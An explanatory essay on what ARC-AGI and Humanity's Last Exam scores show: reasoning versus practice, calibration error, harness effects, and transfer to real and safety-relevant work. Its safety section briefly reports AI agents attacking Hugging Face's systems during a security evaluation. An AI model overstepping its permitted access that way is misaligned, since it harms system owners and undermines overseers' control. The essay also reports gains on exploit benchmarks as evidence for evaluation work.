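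This view is hard to prove wrong. Whether a model solves a new kind of task or fails it, one can always explain the result afterward by saying that its training did or didn't cover the subject. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to measure the coverage first, for instance by counting similar puzzles in the model's training data, and then predict which tasks it would solve.

Many different rules can fit an ARC puzzle's two or three demonstrations, so a search with no sense of which rules are natural should usually find an unintended one. But o3 stated the intended rule for 73% of its correct grids, which suggests it was doing more than that kind of search. Some of its rules do look like the product of a long search, which fits the more sceptical view that ARC puzzles reward search and practice. For one ConceptARC puzzle about extracting a repeated pattern, o3's rule involved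 deleting the background cells, finding the shortest repeating unit in every row, trimming the rows to a common width and then doing much the same for the columns.

Practice clearly improves performance. Mondorf and colleagues trained a network with only 18 million parameters from scratch on the examples in their new puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved 18% of the test grids. With 24, it solved 77%, more than any of the language models solved with three. But an ARC puzzle supplies only a few examples, and with three per puzzle Qwen3.5-27B solved 63% of the grids. It may have practised on many similar puzzles beforehand, but it still had to work out which rule applied to each new one. Practice and reasoning probably both contribute, but these experiments don't show how much each does.

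One could also argue that it doesn't matter how a model reaches a correct answer to a new puzzle. Mitchell's group accepts that reasoning unlike a human's is sometimes an advantage, for example in finding new patterns in protein sequences. The designer's intended rule also has no special standing if another rule fits all the evidence.

This argument works for answers that someone can check. The method still matters when nobody has checked an answer, because it affects how likely the answer is to be right. o3's unintended rules fitted every demonstration but failed on almost half of the test grids. More test grids per puzzle would narrow the disagreement between the two sides, because a rule that gives the right output on ten varied grids is good enough for most purposes, whatever the designer intended.

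### Recall and derivation on HLE

HLE's organisers wanted to test both knowledge and reasoning. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* allows questions about trivia, local customs and precise historical details, but also emphasises mathematics problems that test "deep reasoning skills". The hummingbird question mostly requires recall, while the question about moving the ends of an edge mostly requires derivation.

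Many questions can be answered by either reasoning or recall. One published sample asks about the three steps of a reaction that produces a form of endiandric acid B, a compound found in plants. The first two steps close rings, and the solver must say how many electrons take part in each and whether the ends of the molecule rotate in the same direction or in opposite directions. A chemist can work out the directions from a general rule. With heat, the ends rotate in the same direction if the number of electrons is a multiple of four, and in opposite directions otherwise. The first step involves eight electrons and the second six, so the ends rotate in the same direction in the first and in opposite directions in the second. But the reaction is also a famous textbook example, so someone who remembers it can give the same answer without deriving anything.

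Results by subject give a little evidence about whether models reason as intended. o3-mini is a small model that probably stores fewer facts than o1, yet it did much better on HLE's mathematics questions. This is consistent with those questions depending more on reasoning, although o1 may also have scored lower because the questions were filtered against it. An overall score doesn't show such differences. Mathematics makes up 41% of the test, so the 16.7-point rise from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro could have come entirely from a 41-point gain in mathematics or from a 28-point gain in everything else.

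Results by question type are less useful for judging how models reach their answers. The organisers found that models did better on multiple-choice questions than on exact-answer ones, but a model can guess or eliminate options whatever the subject.

Web search should help most when a model lacks a fact, but Claude Opus 5 still missed 35% of the questions with search and code. Many of those failures were probably not caused by an easily found missing fact. However, some may reflect errors in the answer key, and the organisers had already removed questions that a quick search could answer. A more direct experiment would give a model all the facts a question requires and test whether it could then solve the question.

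HLE's short answers also leave out much of what academic reasoning involves. One of the mathematics questions that Zhai and colleagues corrected asks for the dimension of a certain space, as a formula that works for any whole number $n$. The corrected answer is

$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

A solver could work out the first few cases, get 1, 3 and 6, recognise the pattern and write down the formula. A mathematician would also want a proof that the pattern continues, but an answer can get full marks on HLE without one. In other subjects, HLE's format can't test whether a model can weigh conflicting evidence, defend an interpretation or choose a question worth asking.

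### Do models know when they are wrong?

Part of being an expert is recognising what one doesn't know. HLE's calibration error gives some information about this, and it can change independently of accuracy. The organisers' code sorts a model's answers by stated confidence and splits them into groups of about 100. If group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, with average confidence $c_b$ and accuracy $a_b$, the calibration error is

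$$\sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(c_b-a_b)^2}.$$

This kind of average is never smaller than the difference between a model's average confidence and its accuracy. The model's average confidence therefore can't exceed its accuracy plus its calibration error. This limit helps show whether the error fell because the model became more cautious or just because it got more answers right.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average confidence, at most |
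|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% | 51 | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, original questions | 39.0% | 40 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected questions | 46.8% | 32 | 79% |

The Claude figures come from Zhai and colleagues' test on the text-only questions, and the others from HLE's organisers.

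GPT-5's average stated confidence can't have been above 75%, even though it was far more accurate than GPT-4o or o1. The very high errors of those older models suggest that their average confidence was near its upper limit. If so, GPT-5 stated considerably lower confidence than they did. There is no similar sign of a drop in confidence among Google's models.

With the corrected questions, Claude Opus 4.6's calibration error fell from 40 to 32 while its accuracy rose by almost eight points, so nearly all of the apparent improvement in calibration could come from more of its confident answers matching the new answer key. Wrong official answers make every model look overconfident. If a fifth of the questions were faulty, a model that was certain of every answer, got all the sound questions right and matched the official answer on only a tenth of the faulty ones would still have a calibration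 error of 18.

Models' stated confidence does seem to carry some information. When Zhai and colleagues repaired questions whose wording was ambiguous or incomplete, the models' average confidence in their answers to those questions rose by 2 to 11 points.

If a model's accuracy improves but its calibration doesn't, it gives more right answers but is no better at flagging the wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 61% of the questions right and states 95% confidence every time. A user would have to check every answer to find the 39% that are wrong. A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model is more helpful. If the same model stated 61% confidence every time, its calibration error would be near zero, but the user still couldn't tell which answers to check. The user needs a model whose confidence is high on right answers and low on wrong ones.

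## Do gains on these tests carry over to other work?

Gains on the two tests have carried over to other puzzles and games, but unevenly and sometimes months late. In March 2026, the models that led on ARC-AGI-2 scored no more than 0.5% on its successor, ARC-AGI-3. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same harness. Some small models now do about as well on ARC-AGI-2 as the March leaders did, but still score under 6% on ARC-AGI-3. There is less evidence from open-ended work. Neither HLE nor ARC-AGI-2 measures conduct, dangerous skills or reliability.

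### From puzzles to games

The 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 come with no explanation of the goal or the controls. The player sees a 64×64 grid and makes one move at a time by pressing one of up to five keys, using undo, or clicking a cell. In one maze-like game with guards and moving patrols, the player has to experiment to learn how the guards behave and what counts as winning, and then plan a route. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

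The score depends on the number of moves as well as the number of levels completed. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, ARC Prize took a middling number of moves among the people who finished it, $h$. An AI system that completes the level in $a$ moves scores

$$\min\left(1.15,\frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A system gets full marks for matching the number of moves people take, 25% for taking twice as many, and 4% for taking five times as many, at which point ARC Prize stops the run. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the last counts five times as much as the first, and a system that completes only the first three can't get more than 40%.

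Squaring the ratio can exaggerate a jump. If a system already finishes every level and goes from using four times as many moves as humans to using the same number, its score rises from 6% to 100%, although it completes nothing new. This seems to have mattered little in practice. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model has understood a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The low scores in March reflected a failure to finish levels. A completed level scores at least about 4%, so a model with a total of 0.5% can have completed at most about an eighth of the levels, weighted as in the score.

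The table sets the two tests side by side, with scores from ARC Prize except for GPT-5.5's ARC-AGI-2 score, which is OpenAI's own.

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Harness for ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2% | 0.5% | Standard |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | 0.4% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (high effort) | 88.3% | 30.2% | Standard |
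| September | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (updated) | 78.1% | 5.8% | Not stated |
| November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% | Not stated |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% | Not stated |

The commercial models' scores are imprecise because they come from only 55 semi-private games. Opus 5's score has a margin of error of up to 12 points. Its 22-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is still real, because the margin of error on that lead is at most 14 points.

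### How much of the rise came from the harness?

The standard harness lets a model carry its visible notes from one move to the next, but not its private reasoning. Once the history passes 175,000 characters, the harness also drops the oldest part. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that these limits left GPT-5.6 Sol working out each game again at every move. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of truncating it. The model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

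OpenAI had an interest in finding a better score, but ARC Prize later measured an even larger difference with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the reasoning and uses compaction, raised the model's best score from 62.7% to 99.9% and cut the cost of the run from about $26,000 to $19,000. The Next Web points out that Astra scored 96.7% in this harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

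The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not harnesses built for the test. ARC Prize had found that such harnesses can produce misleading scores. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

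The widely shared comparison after Astra's launch, its 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, reflects both a new model and a new harness. With both models in the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is a better measure of what changed between them. The 99.9% is closer to what a customer would get, because OpenAI offers those settings for ordinary use. The standard harness probably held back some of the earlier models too, so their near-zero scores may overstate how badly their ARC-AGI-2 skills carried over.

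ARC Prize found that Astra, in the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer moves than its human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline excludes everyone who failed to finish the level, so it doesn't represent average human performance. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra scored higher than that in both harnesses on the semi-private games, which are meant to be harder. Its best run cost about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they completed it.

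### A narrow gain or an early one?

The scores in March suggested that the models had become good at coloured-grid puzzles and little else. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, surveyed 82 approaches and found that scores typically fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, whatever the method. They took this as a sign of "fundamental limitations" in combining ideas, and their abstract describes interactive learning as unsolved. (The 13% they give for ARC-AGI-3 comes from a six-game preview in 2025.)

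The other possibility was that models' reasoning had improved enough to raise scores on ARC-AGI-2 but not yet on the harder ARC-AGI-3. That would explain the steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores that followed. But developers could also study the test's format after March and train models on similar games, which would produce the same rise.

Opus 5's result in July started an argument about whether gains on these tests carry over to other work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares it with results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It had beaten Fable 5 by about 10 points on ARC-AGI-3 and Kimi K3 by 30 points on ARC-AGI-2. It also improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on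 ARC-AGI-3.

In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined its rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning considers this consistent with training on games of the same genre. Greg Kamradt, one of ARC-AGI-3's creators, replied that a single weak game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite being far behind overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, though much smaller ones.

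So the gain was probably part general and part specific to the kind of game. A purely specific gain is less likely on ARC-AGI-3 than it was on ARC-AGI-2, because ARC Prize deliberately gave the hidden games different mechanics from the public ones, so practice on the public ones should help less. Models have also had scattered successes at games outside the benchmark. OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial card game that came out after the model's training data ended. James, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, describes Claude Opus 5 as the first model to complete a dungeon he made, although he had adjusted the harness the night before. These are single cases that people chose to publicise, so they show that the models can succeed at such games but not how often they do.

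The small models are the best evidence that a high ARC-AGI-2 score alone doesn't carry over to other work. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which would have placed it near the top in early 2026, but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only two points higher on ARC-AGI-2 but reached 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3. Different harnesses may account for some of the 70-point gap on ARC-AGI-3, but it would be surprising if they accounted for all of it.

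### How scores on different tests move together

Better models tend to score higher on nearly everything. Across the 19 models with scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's results from July to November 2026, the rank correlation is 0.89. This does not establish that one underlying ability drives both scores, because comparing models of different ages and sizes can easily produce a correlation this high. If developers improve two unrelated skills every few months, newer models will be better at both.

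Two tests can also rank models in the same order but show very different gaps between them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored 92.5% and 91.3% on ARC-AGI-2, but were about 90 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. Nobody could have predicted that gap from their ARC-AGI-2 scores. However, GPT-5.6 Sol would have done better with OpenAI's settings.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is an attempt to combine many benchmarks into one scale. It assumes that a single number, $C$, describes how capable a model is. Each benchmark has a difficulty, $D$, and a steepness, $\alpha$, and a model's expected score is

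$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}.$$

Epoch AI looks for the values that best fit all the scores at once. The index can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as scores from other models link the tests they took.

The formula could explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 46 points on ARC-AGI-2 but less than eight on HLE. The same rise in $C$ would produce both gains if ARC-AGI-2 were about six times as steep as HLE. Scores on a steep test jump as models pass its level of difficulty and change little before or after. The gains from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using HLE's text-only subset, would be consistent with a single rise in $C$ if ARC-AGI-2 were only about three times as steep. But the two estimates are less than two standard errors apart, so these results don't rule out a single underlying ability.

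It also gives a rough idea of how much each test adds to an overall estimate. With $n$ questions and a score of $p$, the information a test provides about $C$ is proportional to

$$\alpha^2\,n\,p(1-p).$$

ARC-AGI-2 has far fewer questions than HLE, but its steepness made up for that at the start of 2026, when many models scored near 50%. The two tests were then about equally informative. At 95%, $p(1-p)$ is a fifth of what it is at 50%. For the leading models of late 2026, HLE therefore provides somewhere between two and ten times as much information, depending on which estimate of steepness one uses. (This counts only sampling error. HLE's faulty answers reduce its advantage.)

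A single number leaves out some differences between models. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a large shared component in models' scores on many tests, and a second pattern that set Claude models apart. They were relatively good at tasks in which a model acts over many steps, and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. Two small models, Inkling 2 Small and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did much better on ARC-AGI-2 than on HLE-Diamond, but are more than 90 points behind the best models on ARC-AGI-3. Their scores on HLE-Diamond, a knowledge test, predicted their failure on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games better than their scores on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles did. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason to look at both benchmarks and not to treat either as a proxy for general ability.

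### Longer and more open-ended work

*ARC-AGI-3*, a paper from ARC Prize, claims that the first two versions of its test signalled the reasoning abilities that made coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex successful. The timing supports this better for ARC-AGI-1 than for ARC-AGI-2. The paper dates the advances to between late 2024 and late 2025. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 3% in May 2025. GPT-5.2 had passed 50% by the end of that year, but two of the largest jumps came later, in February 2026.

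The same paper also predicts that gains should carry over to fields where a model has extensive knowledge and its answers can be checked exactly. Programming and mathematics qualify, but much office work doesn't.

When models score close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-2, their rankings there are little help in predicting how they will do on tests that resemble real work. ASCII.jp's *Gemini、ついに覚醒か*, a Japanese article on Google's October launch, gives the company's own figures for the Vals Index, which measures knowledge work, and FrontierSWE v2, which measures programming.

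| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | Vals Index | FrontierSWE v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 63.1% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.3% | 67.0% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 68.9% | 55.0% |

The three models' order on the Vals Index is the reverse of their order on ARC-AGI-2. Astra beats Argon by 10 points on FrontierSWE v2, compared with four on ARC-AGI-2. Both results are weak evidence, because gaps of two to four points on ARC-AGI-2 could be chance and Google ran the comparison for its own launch. Still, on these figures, a buyer who picked a model for office work by its ARC-AGI-2 score would have picked the worst of the three.

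METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's first report, in March 2025, put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at just under an hour. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was about 15 minutes. The method is limited because the tasks were mostly in software, with results that a program could score. Also, once models complete nearly all the tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of very long ones.

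Paid work is a stricter check because a client has to want the result. HLE's organisers also built the Remote Labor Index from 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compared AI agents' work with a paid freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent produced work that a reasonable client would accept on 2.5% of the projects, while the top HLE score without tools was about 25%. The agents of late 2026 are much more capable, so these figures show only the gap between the two measures a year earlier.

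OpenAI's GDPval tests models on professional tasks. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. According to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes, OpenAI hasn't published a GDPval score for Astra. The launch therefore lacks the company's most direct measure of the work it hopes to automate, though the missing score doesn't mean Astra performs badly.

Research is even less like answering a question with a short answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. This fits the HLE organisers' statement that a high score wouldn't show an ability to do research. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the original authors may have preferred their own approaches.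 But ARC Prize's account would predict this combination of competent engineering and unconvincing research, because a program can check whether code runs but not whether a study is convincing.

### What safety decisions need

Someone deciding whether to release a model, or how closely to supervise it, needs information that HLE and ARC-AGI-2 scores don't provide, such as how the model behaves when it is stuck or when breaking a rule would help it succeed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation. According to the Chinese version of OpenAI's launch page for Astra, the company then built a separate test modelled on the incident to see what a model does when its task is difficult. Neither benchmark could have shown this, because HLE records whether an answer is right and ARC puzzles give a model no system to attack.

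Dangerous skills also need their own tests, because they can improve substantially while ARC-AGI-2 scores barely change. The software developer Simon Willison compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on two computer-security benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from Sol's 78.5%, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, up from 30.3%. Astra's ARC-AGI-2 score was only 2.5 points higher than Sol's, a difference that chance could explain.

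Reliability is the third gap, and a high average score can be misleading about it. If a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, it finishes the whole job without a mistake only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. A four-point difference between two high scores can therefore matter a great deal to a user, even when a benchmark of 120 tasks is too small to confirm it. ARC-AGI-2 also allows two tries at each answer, while work for an employer or a patient may allow only one.

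In November 2026 Google released a test aimed at this problem. *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 elementary prompts, with slight variations to test whether a model consistently gets the same kind of question right. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. Google reports significant progress over the previous six months, but it is also running a competition for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, so it evidently expects people to find some.

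### The opposite mistake

The gains still deserve attention, because people who discounted progress on benchmarks have often been wrong. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts for MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecasters expected the best score to be about 13% by June 2022, but it was 50%.

ARC Prize's experts have made similar mistakes about their own tests. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, they expected the number of moves to keep distinguishing people from AI, because even a system that solved a game might need far more exploration. Within six months of the launch, GPT-6 Astra used about half as many moves per level as the human baseline. *ARC-AGI-3* also described machines capable of highly efficient adaptation as "still well outside our reach". That sentence refers to adaptation that produces major innovations, so Astra's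 games haven't refuted it, but a reader in April 2026 would hardly have expected Astra's result.

Predictions have also been too high. HLE's organisers thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, but the best score they had measured by then was 38.3%.

In March 2026 there was good evidence that high ARC-AGI-2 scores didn't carry over to unfamiliar games. That was true of the models of that month, but it would have been a mistake to expect the same of the next ones. This kind of mistake can be serious, because preparations for a dangerous skill have to start before a model has it. In November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, OpenAI restricted a model called GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. In testing, the model had found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox.
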